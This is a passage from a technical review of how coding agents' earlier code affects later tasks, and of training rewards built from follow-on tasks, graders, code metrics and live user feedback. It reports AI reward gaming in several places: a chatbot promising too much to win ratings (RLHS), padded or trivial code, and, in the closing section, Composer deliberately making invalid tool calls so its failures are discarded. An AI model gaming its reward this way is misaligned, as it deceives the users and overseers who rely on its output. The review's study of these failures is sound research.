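Given their intervals, the results differ less than the headline findings suggest. SWE-Maintain's finding that passing code carries no disadvantage larger than half a point applies to the stricter measure, which includes the earlier tests. On the new task alone, the disadvantage could be as large as 3.8 points, close to the 4.05 that Patel and colleagues found for bug fixes. The larger gaps in CodeThread come from features and refactoring. SWE-Maintain leaves out pure refactoring, and although 81 of its 300 tasks add features, its developer patches are mostly short. SWE-Maintain also used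 newer models, which may matter because the disadvantage clearly depends on the model. In CodeThread, GPT-5 lost little while GLM 4.7 lost a great deal.

SWE-Maintain also contains individual cases of code debt. Of its 619 clean pairs, 36 succeeded only when starting from human code, although 53 succeeded only when starting from the agent's. In one of the 36, the task was to make a scheduling library work under Python 3. The developer defined a module-wide replacement for a function name that Python 3 had dropped. The agent fixed only the lines that the task exercised, and its code passed the tests for that task and the next. Later code in the project relied on the developer's replacement, so at the third task 8 of 10 tests failed because of undefined names in code unrelated to the request. As in CodeThread, the later code followed the developer's choices, which puts any other solution at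 a disadvantage.

Both experiments fit the view that current agents' difficulties come mostly from wrong behaviour in the code, only some of which the tests catch. Code that passes thorough tests seems to cause the next agent little trouble on small, local changes, but more when the next task involves many functions. Running the same models on both benchmarks would test this directly.

Both experiments give the follow-on task to an agent, while *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) gave it to people. Participants wrote code with or without a coding agent and then had to extend it without one until it passed new tests. Those who had used an agent did better on the extension, but this advantage reversed once the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the original code. As in SWE-Maintain, correct code was easier to extend. The agent users also understood their code less well, so the results don't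 show whether the code itself was harder to extend or only less familiar to them.

### What each answer implies for a reward

If inherited test failures cause the problems in follow-on tasks, the ordinary test reward already covers much of the effect. In SWE-Maintain, an inherited failure at the second task means that the agent's first change failed its own hidden tests. An all-or-nothing reward would have given that attempt zero, so a follow-on task would only penalise the same fault again. It would help to carry the tests of every earlier task forward as pass-to-pass tests. Under the reward that Mehta and colleagues used, an agent could then gain nothing by breaking an old feature to finish a new one. The drawback is the extra time needed to run the accumulated tests.

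Code debt needs a different approach, since all the first steps that CodeThread compares would earn the same test reward. A designer would have to include the outcome of a follow-on task in the training reward, or anticipate the problem and write tests for it. Since error handling was the clearest predictor, tests that check which errors a function raises might provide some of the benefit of follow-on tasks with far fewer resources.

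Carrying tests forward is cheaper than running follow-on tasks, but it would not have exposed the discarded timeout error in the payment client, which the follow-on task in week 2 did expose. However, the average difference between good and bad starting code is about five points, so one follow-on result is weak evidence about any single change. On this evidence, a team with a limited budget should extend its regression tests before it pays for follow-on tasks.

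### Longer chains of tasks

Chains of five, ten or more tasks are closer to how people use coding agents, but their results are harder to interpret. The strongest model in Zeng and colleagues' benchmark completed 18.5% of the 69 chains, which contain 574 steps, or about 8.3 each. A model with an 82% chance of passing each step, unaffected by its earlier code, would complete about 19% of chains of that length. A low completion rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a model's earlier code made later steps harder. Measuring that effect requires a comparison with the same steps starting from clean code.

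*Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026) compares coding agents in isolated and sequential settings, using SWE-STEPS, a dataset of 168 chains covering 963 pull requests from six Python repositories. In the isolated setting, the agent starts every pull request from the project's human-written code. In the sequential setting, one agent works through the whole chain in a single repository and keeps its conversation. After each cycle of work, the agent can see which tests failed and try again.

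The measurements come from subsets of the data. On the smaller one, which has 80 pull requests in 15 chains, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 66.25% of the pull requests in isolation and 43.75% in sequence. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 51.25% to 31.25%. The other three models lost between 7.5 and 11.25 points, so the paper's headline figure, an overstatement of up to 20 points, describes the worst cases. Together the five models solved 57 fewer pull requests in sequence, and 34 of those were in Sqlglot, a repository that supplies a quarter of the subset.

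Much of the loss may have little to do with code, because a long conversation can confuse an agent even if the code in the repository is perfect. Shastry's team had a language model classify the 45 failures of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the sequential setting. In 20 of them, more than the 18 pull requests that the model lost between the two settings, the agent had gone back to solving an earlier request. On the data library Pandas, for example, the agent mistook test output from an earlier pull request for its current assignment and rebuilt the old feature without fixing the reported bug.

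*ChainSWE* (2026) has a design that separates these effects. For a chain of bugs in one repository, it runs the agent in three modes:

- from the human fixes for all earlier bugs;
- from the agent's own earlier patches, with a fresh conversation for each bug;
- from the agent's own patches, with the conversation carried over as well.

The difference between the first two modes measures the effect of the inherited code, and the difference between the last two measures the effect of memory. SWE-Maintain's fresh sessions correspond to the second mode, which may be one reason it finds a loss of 5.6 points while SWE-STEPS finds losses of up to 22.5.

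The largest reported gap comes from *SWE-Milestone* (2026), which compares agents that keep developing a codebase with agents that start each milestone from the project's own version. The conference version, *EvoClaw*, tests 12 models on 98 milestones from seven projects. Agents solved over 80% of tasks in isolation and under 38% in continuous development, and they completed 13% of the projects. Milestones depend on one another, so a mistake in an early one can spoil many later ones. In SWE-Maintain, the gap grows from the second task to the third, which is consistent with this explanation.

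### SlopCodeBench: agents that live with their own designs

The benchmarks above mostly place an agent in a codebase whose architecture people have already settled. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has the agent start from nothing and then extend its own program as the requirements change. It has 36 problems with 196 checkpoints in total. In one problem, the agent writes a code-search tool for Python files, then adds support for JavaScript and C++ at the second checkpoint and for three more languages at the fifth. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python has to rewrite it later. The instructions specify only the program's external behaviour, and the agent cannot see the tests or its previous conversations.

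The benchmark scores each checkpoint in three ways. A strict pass requires every test, including those from earlier checkpoints. An isolated pass requires every test for the current checkpoint, and a core pass requires only the tests for behaviour that the instructions explicitly state or show. None of the 15 models tested passed every checkpoint of any problem. GPT 5.5 had the highest strict score, 14.8%.

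Newer models have hardly improved on the strict score. On the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, which lists 34 combinations of model and settings, GPT-6 Astra leads with 16.33% (32 checkpoints, compared with 29 for GPT 5.5). Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 reach 14.29% and 13.27%. GPT-6 Astra passes 31.63% of checkpoints in isolation, so when its new feature fully works, some earlier test still fails almost half the time. This is consistent with SWE-Maintain's emphasis on inherited failures, though the score does not distinguish failures the agent inherited from those it had just caused.

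Orlanski's team also measures the code itself, in two ways. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. Each function $f$ has a mass

$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{SLOC}(f)}$$

where CC is cyclomatic complexity and SLOC the number of source lines. Erosion is the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. Take a program with one function of complexity 12 and 64 lines, and four functions of complexity 3 and 16 lines. The large function has a mass of 12 × 8 = 96 and each small one 3 × 4 = 12, so erosion is 96 / 144, or about 0.67. Splitting the large function into two, each with a complexity of 7, would bring the figure down to zero.

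Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match a pattern of wasteful code, such as rebuilding a list by hand where a built-in filter would do. The paper's version has 137 such patterns. A line that meets both conditions counts once. If a 200-line program has 60 wasteful lines and 40 duplicates, with 20 lines in both groups, its verbosity is (60 + 40 − 20) / 200 = 0.4.

Erosion rose during a problem in 77% of runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average agent program scored 0.68 on erosion and 0.44 on verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for 473 open-source Python repositories. Erosion also increased in 53% of the human repositories as they developed, but in much smaller steps. The comparison is loose because the agent programs are small and were built from nothing within a few sessions, while people have maintained the libraries for years.

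The rise in verbosity came almost entirely from duplication. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) reports a decline in reuse that would produce such duplication. Over a chain of tasks, agents became less likely to reuse functions they had written themselves, even though the instructions kept listing those functions. The reuse rate fell by 8 to 24 percentage points between the second task and the last. Agents also read less of the existing code, opening 76% to 91% of the relevant repository functions at the start but only 16% to 51% by the last task.

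### How well static quality metrics predict later success

The core pass rate in SlopCodeBench fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last, while erosion and verbosity rose. The worsening code may have caused the drop, but later checkpoints may also be harder, and the benchmark doesn't run the same checkpoint starting from better code to separate the two effects.

Orlanski and colleagues explicitly told agents to avoid wasteful and over-engineered code, and the metrics improved a great deal. GPT 5.5's average erosion dropped from 0.49 to 0.21, but its strict score fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. For GPT 5.4, erosion dropped from 0.51 to 0.28, while the strict score fell by 1.5 points and the isolated score rose by 2.0. Large improvements in these metrics therefore need not bring more success later in the chain. This result is not evidence that clean code is useless, since the instruction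 may have diverted effort from correctness.

Across models, too, lower erosion does not always come with a higher strict score. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, GPT-6 Sol at medium effort has the highest erosion of all 34 entries, 0.789, and the second-highest strict score, 15.31%. One configuration of MiniMax M2.7 has an erosion of 0.508 and a strict score of 2.55%.

In SWE-STEPS, Shastry and colleagues used SonarQube, a code analyser, and found that agent code had more cognitive complexity and more estimated technical debt than the developers' code for the same chains of pull requests. They present this as a hidden drawback. In their example, however, Gemini 3 Pro solved all seven pull requests in a chain for the library Haystack, even though its code's estimated debt rose sharply at the end. The debt did not cause a failure in this chain, though it might have in a longer one.

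The paired experiments test the connection most directly because they compare each metric with whether the next task failed. CodeThread found no connection for its four metrics after the first step. SWE-Maintain examined six properties of the agent's earlier change, including its size, complexity and number of dependent functions, and none predicted which clean starting points would hinder the next task.

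Both null results are weaker than they sound. SWE-Maintain's analysis of hindrance rests on 36 failures. For each standard deviation of extra lines, its interval runs from roughly half the odds of failure to 2.7 times the odds, so a substantial effect in either direction is possible. CodeThread's detailed instructions and fixed function signatures probably kept the two versions similar in structure, and a metric that barely varies cannot predict much. Neither experiment lasted long enough to produce the very long functions found in SlopCodeBench, where one model's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints. The results therefore do not show that badly structured code is harmless in large or old projects. They do suggest that rewarding short code would have done little for the next task in these experiments, and the evidence that rewarding simpler code would have helped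 is weak.

SWE-Maintain found two properties of agent-written changes that helped with later tasks that agents failed when starting from human code. The first was lower cognitive complexity than the developers' change. Each standard deviation of difference went with odds of success from the agent's own code about 2.6 times as high (95% interval 1.1 to 12), but lower complexity showed no clear link with hindrance or token use. The second was overlap with the functions that the next task needed to modify. Each standard deviation of overlap went with odds of success 2.2 times as high on those tasks, and with 14% fewer tokens on tasks that agents solved from both starting points. No static metric could include this overlap at the time of the change, because it depends on the next task.

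## Turning follow-on tasks into a training reward

A test reward gives the same score to every patch that passes, including patches that make the next task harder. The most direct remedy is to run some follow-on tasks on top of each patch during training and add their results to the reward:

$$R(p) = T(p) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} S_k(p)$$

Here $T(p)$ is the immediate test result of patch $p$, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A successor is an agent run that attempts one follow-on task, starting from code that includes $p$. There are $K$ successors, and $S_k(p)$ is 1 if successor $k$ passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much later success counts.

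In the paired experiments, follow-on tasks revealed an average drop of about five points, measured over hundreds of tasks or more. Using follow-on tasks as a training reward is harder because the reward must score one patch at a time.

### The weight on later success

A patch can fail its own tests and still be easy to build on, for instance because it changed almost nothing. If $\lambda$ is below 1, such a patch always scores lower than one that passes, because a failing patch gets at most $\lambda$ and a passing one at least 1. A stricter rule gives failing patches zero reward and skips their successor tasks, which also saves computation.

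Under some training methods the size of $\lambda$ matters less than it seems to. They divide each attempt's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight attempts in a group pass, and let $m_i$ be the average success of the successors on patch $i$. The advantage is then

$$\frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R} = \frac{\lambda\,(m_i - \bar m)}{\lambda\,\sigma_m} = \frac{m_i - \bar m}{\sigma_m}$$

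and the weight cancels out. The follow-on results drive the update at full strength, even if the eight patches are equally good and their scores differ only by luck. Subtracting the average without dividing by the standard deviation keeps $\lambda$ in force.

When a model is strong, groups of attempts that all pass are common, and a pass/fail reward provides no training signal from them. The training recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) discards any group whose attempts all pass or all fail and samples more tasks to replace it. Adding a follow-on term to the reward would make the all-pass groups informative again.

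### Where the follow-on tasks come from

Repository history supplies requests that people made and tests that developers wrote. Patel and colleagues could use 1,377 of the 1,687 tasks in their four benchmarks, so single follow-on tasks are not scarce. But $K = 8$ requires eight tasks that build on the same change, and CodeThread provides only one for each first step, while SWE-Maintain provides two. Running one follow-on task eight times would average out random variation in the successors' performance, but it would still test the patch against only one request.

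Tests taken from a project's history also favour patches that resemble the developers' own, as in the scheduling library whose later code relied on one developer's replacement for a missing name. Training on such tests would partly teach an agent to guess what the original developers did. Written specifications avoid this if they describe only a program's external behaviour, as those of Orlanski and colleagues do. Their benchmark has too few checkpoints for training, which needs thousands of tasks. A language model could write more if someone checked that each task was solvable and its tests were fair.

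The follow-on tasks also have to depend on the code the patch changed. Suppose successors solve 75% of tasks that build on a sound payment client, but fail every task that depends on the timeout error when they build on the careless version. Their expected success rate on the careless patch is 66% if one task in eight depends on that error, and 37.5% if half do. Choosing tasks close to the change can therefore strengthen the signal more than adding successors.

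### Who attempts the follow-on tasks

The model in training is the obvious choice of successor, since in practice agents often extend code that a copy of themselves wrote. Its runs could double as training attempts with their own test rewards, which would offset some of the extra compute. However, group comparison assumes that every attempt at a task starts from the same code. If eight successors attempt one follow-on task on eight different patches, that assumption fails, and a successor that inherited a bad patch would get a negative advantage for a mistake made in the earlier attempt.

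Follow-on scores are easier to interpret when the successor is a frozen copy, whose parameters stay fixed. If scores rise on the same tasks, the patches have become easier for that copy to build on, whereas a successor still in training might only have improved. However, code that suits the frozen copy may not suit later models, and rewarding a frozen successor's results can bring back reward hacking.

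A weaker successor model costs less per run and might be more easily derailed by poor code, though the evidence for the second point is mixed. On SWE-bench Pro in CodeThread, GLM 4.7 solved 45.2% of follow-on tasks from human code and 32.0% from its own, while GPT-5 went from 39.0% to 39.8%. GLM was the stronger model on human code, yet only its solve rate fell. Each model inherited its own code, so these figures don't show whether GLM was more sensitive to poor code or wrote worse code to begin with. A designer would have to give several candidate successors the same good and bad patches and compare how much each one's solve rate differs between them. A candidate that solves nearly every task, or almost none, would not be useful.

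### Subtracting the success rate on a reference patch

The reward could also subtract how well successors do on a reference patch, usually the one the project's developers wrote:

$$R(p) = T(p) + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} S_k(p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} S_k(p_{\text{ref}})\right)$$

The bonus is the paired difference from the earlier experiments, applied to a single patch. If successors solve 3 of 8 tasks on the agent's patch and 3 of 8 on the developers' patch, the tasks were probably hard and the bonus is zero.

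In group-relative training, subtracting the reference rate often changes nothing. When all eight attempts face the same follow-on tasks, they share the same reference rate, which cancels out when the method subtracts the group average. Subtracting the reference rate helps only if attempts face different follow-on tasks or the method compares rewards across tasks. Reference runs are more useful before training, for finding and removing follow-on tasks that successors cannot solve even from the developers' code.

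### Two patches with eight successors each

Suppose two versions of the payment client both pass their tests. Successors then attempt eight follow-on tasks on each version, solving 6 on the first and 3 on the second. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the rewards are 1.375 and about 1.19. A reward based only on tests would have given both versions 1.

The gap in success rates is 0.75 − 0.375 = 0.375, and its standard error is

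$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{8} + \frac{0.375 \times 0.625}{8}} \approx 0.23$$

so the gap is about 1.6 standard errors, short of the two that researchers usually ask for. Put differently, if the nine successes had landed on the sixteen runs at random, one patch would have led by three or more about 31% of the time.

Using the same eight tasks for both patches helps a little. In the clearest case, the first patch succeeds on the three tasks that the second does and on three others, so the patches differ on three tasks, all in favour of the first. But if the patches were equally good, all three differences would favour the same patch one time in four.

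The example is also optimistic, since it corresponds to a fault that breaks half of the follow-on tasks. The table shows how many follow-on tasks each patch would need for the gap to reach two standard errors, assuming independent runs.

| Situation | Success on the better patch | Success on the worse patch | Successors needed per patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault breaks half of the follow-on tasks | 75% | 37.5% | 12 |
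| Fault breaks a third | 75% | 50% | 28 |
| Fault breaks one in eight | 75% | 65.6% | 188 |
| Average human–agent gap in CodeThread | 53% | 48% | about 800 |

A noisy reward can still improve the model, because comparison errors that come from luck tend to cancel over thousands of tasks. However, the model needs many more attempts to learn the same thing than it would with a cleaner reward.

### The cost of nine runs per patch

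Each patch in the example takes nine agent runs, one to write it and eight to test it. A group of eight attempts therefore takes 72 runs instead of 8, or 48 if five attempts pass and the trainer skips the follow-on tasks for the other three.

Coding runs are already the most resource-intensive part of training. For *Rufus-Air*, each reward required a sandbox and a test run after an episode of tens to hundreds of tool calls, and the coding stage used only about 4,000 tasks. Successors also add waiting time because they cannot start until the patch is done, and the whole group must wait for the slowest one. If about 2% of successors ran past an hour, as attempts did in Beam's training, a group with 40 of them would include at least one such run 55% of the time.

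Snapshots can save some time. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) saves the sandbox's whole disk after every turn and can start several independent continuations from any saved state. It uses this to resume failed attempts from a point before the mistake, which reduced the time per step by 39.5% when training a 27-billion-parameter model. With a snapshot of the finished patch, eight successors would not each have to reinstall and rebuild the project. The saving would probably be smaller than in *SPROUT*, because each successor still has a whole task to do.

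### No published training run uses this reward

As of early December 2026, no published training run appears to reward a coding agent for the success of later tasks done on top of its patch. None of the five reward types in the survey by Masud and colleagues covers this. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) reviewed 628 studies, published up to October 2026, of techniques for improving the quality of generated code, and sorted the techniques by the source of their signal. The sources include tests, static analysers, profilers, humans and reward models, but not later tasks. The four kinds of reward in *The Verification Horizon* come from tests, an agent that tries out web pages, user feedback, and an agent that inspects a finished codebase. Companies keep much of their training private, so an unpublished run may exist.

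Some methods pass credit backwards in time, but only between tries at the same problem. *MURPHY* (2025) shows a model the test feedback on its failed code, lets it try again, and assigns part of the credit for later tries to earlier ones. *MusaCoder* (2026), which deals with code for graphics processors, combines the score of the first try with the best score of any try and gives the first score more weight. Both rewards measure whether a draft led to a working solution, but not what happens when somebody builds something new on that solution.

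The closest match to the formula trains a model that writes notes. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOS*, pair a frozen model that carries out tasks with a second model, the curator, that maintains a collection of written advice for it. Each training example is a group of related tasks, and the first one starts with no advice. The main part of the curator's reward is the average success on the remaining tasks:

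$$r^{\text{task}} = \frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{i=2}^{|G|}\mathbf{1}[\text{task } i \text{ succeeds}]$$

The reward also includes smaller terms for valid edits, brevity, and advice that a judge model rates as useful. In a text-based simulation of household chores, the frozen model succeeded on 61.2% of tasks with the trained curator, 53.1% with the same curator before training, and 47.9% without any notes. *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar advice editor, which is instructed to make edits that help future agents on similar tasks.

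SkillOS shows that success on later tasks can serve as a reward for an earlier action, but its setting is much easier than software development. A chore takes the model about 19 steps, so running later tasks takes little compute. The system also looks up relevant advice for every new task, whereas a patch affects a later task only if that task touches the same code.

Judging advice by its measured effect also works better than relying on a model's opinion of it, even when the measurement isn't used for training. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026) has an agent practise with random parts of its notes left out, then keeps the notes that raise success. Average success was 66.9%, against 53.8% when the agent picked which notes to keep. The method first groups notes into blocks large enough to have a measurable effect, to address the problem in the table above. Code is harder to group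 this way because later code usually depends on a patch and cannot run without it.

### Ranking the patches that pass

Gagar, the method in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, separates passing patches without running any later task. After a group of 16 attempts finishes, a grader model gets all the patches, test results and work logs in one workspace, where it can read the repository and run checks of its own. It scores each passing patch from 1 to 5 on five criteria, with these weights:

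- suitability of the approach, 30%
- precision of the implementation, 25%
- minimality of the changes, 20%
- avoidance of side effects, 15%
- consistency with the codebase, 10%

The scores and any flagged problems place each patch in one of three tiers, and its tier and rank determine a factor $f_i$ between 0.2 and 1. The method then redistributes the credit that the passing patches share:

$$A_i^{\star} = (1 - \bar R)\,\frac{f_i}{\bar f}$$

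$\bar R$ is the group's pass rate and $\bar f$ the average factor among the passing patches. Failed attempts keep their usual negative advantage.

In the payment example, with three failures and five passes, every passing patch starts with an advantage of 0.375. Suppose the grader ties the four sound patches in the top tier, with a factor of 1. It marks the fifth patch down for side effects because of the discarded error, but rates its changes as suitably small. By Gagar's rules that patch belongs in the middle tier, where, as the only patch, it gets a factor of 0.85. The sound patches end up with advantages of 0.387 and the careless one with 0.329. If the careless patch were in the bottom tier instead, the figures would be 0.446 and 0.089. Its advantage is positive in both cases, so training still makes it more likely, but less strongly than the others.

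Xiaomi's researchers tested Gagar on a model with 310 billion parameters. With pass/fail rewards alone, the model's score on DeepSWE fell from 58.5% at step 20 to 50.2% at step 28, when they stopped the run. With Gagar, it scored 62.2% at step 28 and used about 16% fewer turns per attempt. A separate model ranked patches without knowing which run they came from, and the Gagar patches that passed won 69.8% of their comparisons. The ranking model used the same five criteria as the grader, so this is evidence that training moved the model towards those criteria, but only weak evidence about whether later work became easier.

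Another experiment is relevant to any scheme that lowers the reward for passing patches, including a follow-on penalty. When the researchers reduced the credit of weaker patches without giving it to better ones, negative updates outweighed positive ones. Attempts grew from 47,100 to 114,100 tokens over 30 steps, and the final score was 56.2%. Adding the follow-on term to the reward before subtracting the group average would avoid this imbalance.

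Gagar captures problems that an expert reviewer could foresee, such as redundant fallback logic or a change to unrelated behaviour. One grading run of about ten minutes covers 16 patches, whereas testing them on successors with $K = 8$ would take up to 128 runs. However, Gagar does not check whether the grader's predictions are right. Most of the follow-on failures in CodeThread remain unexplained, so a grader may not know what to look for.

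### Code-quality metrics as reward

A static analyser is cheaper still. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, built one that checks Python code for problems with maintainability, security, reliability and performance, and returns a score in under a second. GRPO is the usual name for training by comparison within a group. Each finding has a weight according to its severity, from 0.5 for a remark to 10 for a critical problem, and with a total weight of $W$ the quality score is $1/(1+W)$. The whole reward is

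$$r = 0.2\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{correct}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{quality}}$$

where $r_{\text{correct}}$ is the share of tests that pass.

The experiment used three small models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, trained on 200 synthetic problems. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the analyser's quality score was 0.878 with the quality reward and 0.766 without it, and the model also passed more tests (69.0% against 56.7%). Human judges who didn't know which model had written which code preferred the quality-trained output in 78.6% of 159 comparisons, which is better evidence than the analyser's score. The smallest model also wrote cleaner code, but at the expense of correctness, passing 21.7% of tests instead of 30.5%.

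The weights can score failing code above working code. Well-formatted code that fails every test but triggers no findings earns 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.70, while code that passes every test but has one medium-severity finding earns 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5/3.5, or about 0.64. Kadam's review reports cases where reinforcement learning on a single automated quality signal led models to write trivial code. In Kadam's own experiments, training methods beat picking the best of several samples only on the issue counts that the analysers themselves compute.

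The analyser detects some of the problems that make code harder for the next reader, such as dead code, tangled functions and missing type annotations. It also flags exception handlers that do nothing, which is close to the fault in the payment client. It might miss a handler that returns an empty result, though, because that handler does something.

The evidence on whether improving a code metric helps with the next task is discouraging. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) gave agents metrics while they worked, without training on them. After every turn that changed code, the agent received a list of the functions it had just touched whose cyclomatic complexity exceeded 6, and in one version also the lines its own tests had missed. A control group got the same reminder without the measurements. On SlopCodeBench, reports with both measurements cut erosion in GPT-6 Luna's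 programs from 0.696 to about 0.01. However, the share of hidden tests that programs passed at the last checkpoint did not improve, changing by −1.7 points pooled over four models (95% interval −3.6 to +0.1).

Much of the drop in erosion came from moving code into helper functions. When the researchers merged helpers that had only one caller back into that caller, 8% to 18% of the drop remained for three of the four models. Chapados and colleagues expect simpler code to help in much larger codebases, but no experiment has tested this yet. At the scale of current benchmarks, a reward based on complexity would mostly teach agents to split functions.

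### Feedback after simulated outcomes

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) delays the judgement itself until after an outcome, although the outcome is simulated and the setting is a shopping chatbot. Models often learn from people's ratings of their answers, which people usually give at the end of a conversation, before they know whether the advice was good. A chatbot can therefore earn a high rating by promising too much. For example, a customer who wants a television with 8K resolution is pleased to hear that one has it, and finds out later that it doesn't.

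In the experiment, a simulated customer talks to the chatbot and chooses one of three products or none. Under immediate feedback, a larger language model playing the customer compares two such conversations right after they end. Under hindsight feedback, it compares them after the simulation reveals whether the chosen product met the customer's needs. Each task had 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation. The researchers also calculated the customer's true benefit. It is 0 for buying nothing, −1 for a product that fails the requirement, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable one costs $400 gives 0.8.

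With immediate feedback, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model's satisfaction ratings rose while the true benefit fell below zero. With hindsight feedback, both rose, and the true benefit ended up positive. The hindsight-trained models also did better in tests with human participants.

The method works because the simulated outcome depends on the product's actual features rather than on what the chatbot says about them. An immediate rater has to predict the outcome from the chatbot's words, so a false claim raises the rating. Even a simulator that makes mistakes gives the chatbot no reason to lie, as long as the mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot says. Similarly, a grader that reads an agent's comments and work log can be swayed by a confident explanation of a patch, whereas a successor's test results depend on whether the code works for the next task.

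RLHS captures the difference between how good a result looks at handover and how good it turns out to be, which is the part of later problems that a test reward misses. It has no counterpart to code debt, because each conversation ends in one purchase and nothing builds on it. The simulator is also given the customer's needs in advance. A patch's later problems depend on requests that nobody has made yet, which a simulator would have to predict.

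## Learning from what users do with the code afterwards

A successor run or a simulated purchase stands in for a person who uses the result. A company whose coding assistant already has many users can record what those people do with its output, such as keeping an edit, deleting it or complaining in the next message, and train on the record. One of the most detailed public accounts comes from Cursor, the company behind a code editor with a built-in coding agent. (The editor has since become Grok Build, as Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reported.)

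### Accepting or rejecting a suggestion

Cursor first used this kind of training for Tab, a model that predicts a developer's next edit as she types. She accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key, and any other action counts as a rejection. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor collects a lot of this feedback.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how to turn them into a reward. Suppose the model should show a suggestion only if the developer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. The designer can then give 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

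$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted earns an average reward of 0.15. One with a 10% chance earns −0.15, so the model does better by showing nothing. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Speed matters because the update rule assumes on-policy data, meaning data from the same version of the model that is being trained. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and dismissed fewer.

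GitHub got a similar improvement without live rewards. It trained the model behind Copilot's next edit suggestions on editing sessions from volunteers inside the company, and later on scores from a large reasoning model. It used live accept and hide rates only to choose which finished version to ship. Its May release showed 18.8% fewer suggestions and had a 23.2% higher acceptance rate. This method was slower, though, and nearly thirty candidates over the following summer failed to beat that release.

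An accept rate also rewards suggestions for being easy to accept. For example, a suggestion that closes a bracket is nearly always right but saves only one keystroke. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a heavy focus on acceptance could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub therefore began to optimise for accepted and retained characters as well, which count only the text that stays in the file. An early reinforcement-learning version then made its completions too long by padding them with comments, until GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary ones.

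A rejection shows that a suggestion was wrong, but not what would have been right. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gets that information from the code that developers at Tencent Cloud finally left in place. When the model makes a suggestion, the system records the text just before and just after the cursor. It then tracks the code between them until the developer moves to another file or changes the surrounding text. A language model trims that code to the length of a single suggestion, and the result is treated as the answer the model should have given. In live use, the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

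This method measures code survival only briefly, while the developer stays in one place. It also assumes that the code she leaves is correct. If she had accepted the payment client code that discards an error and moved on, the method would have trained the model to write the same code again.

### A new version of Composer every five hours

Composer is Cursor's own model for its coding agent, which edits files and runs commands where Tab only suggests the next edit. In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how they train it on live use:

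1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint, a saved version of the model, to its users.
2. The editor records how people respond, and Cursor's systems turn billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. A training step adjusts the model's parameters.
4. The team runs the new version on its evaluation suites, including its own CursorBench, to look for regressions.
5. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one and the cycle starts again.

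The whole cycle takes about five hours. Its main advantage is that nobody has to simulate the user. A sandbox can reproduce a developer's computer fairly well, but the developer, who notices things and changes her mind, is much harder to reproduce. For evaluation, *SWE-Together* (2026) replays real sessions with a simulated user and counts how often that user has to correct the agent, giving less weight to gentle nudges. Jackson's team considers such work promising but argues that a simulated user always adds some error.

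The team ran an A/B test of Composer 1.5, giving different users different versions and comparing the results. The test took place in Auto, an option that lets Cursor choose the model.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (how long the user waits) | −10.3% |

The gains are small, and Cursor gives neither the starting rates nor the margins of error. If 80% of edits had persisted before, a relative rise of 2.28% would raise that to about 81.8%. Some of the drop in complaints may also come from the faster responses. Daily Dose of DS, a site that teaches machine learning, gives kept edits and dissatisfied follow-ups as examples of what goes into the reward. If that is right, training improved the same measures it was rewarded for, which is weaker evidence that the code improved.

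Most interactions are short, so Composer gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. That feedback reflects a little of what happens after the agent finishes its work, which a test reward never does. In the payment example, the engineer would have seen a working retry and kept the code, and the failed task in week 2 would have come too late to affect the reward. Rahman and colleagues found that the median time to the next commit was about ten days for files changed by agents, and Cursor could release 48 new versions of Composer in that time. If the reward depended on the next commit, each model would therefore be trained on the behaviour of a much older one.

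### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and sometimes a call is invalid. Cursor's pipeline originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make one on tasks where it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward.

A discarded example gives no reward, but training still encouraged it, probably because training lowers the probability of responses that users disliked. The probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 1, so when honest attempts at a hard task become less likely, responses that are never penalized become more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and scoring them as failures.

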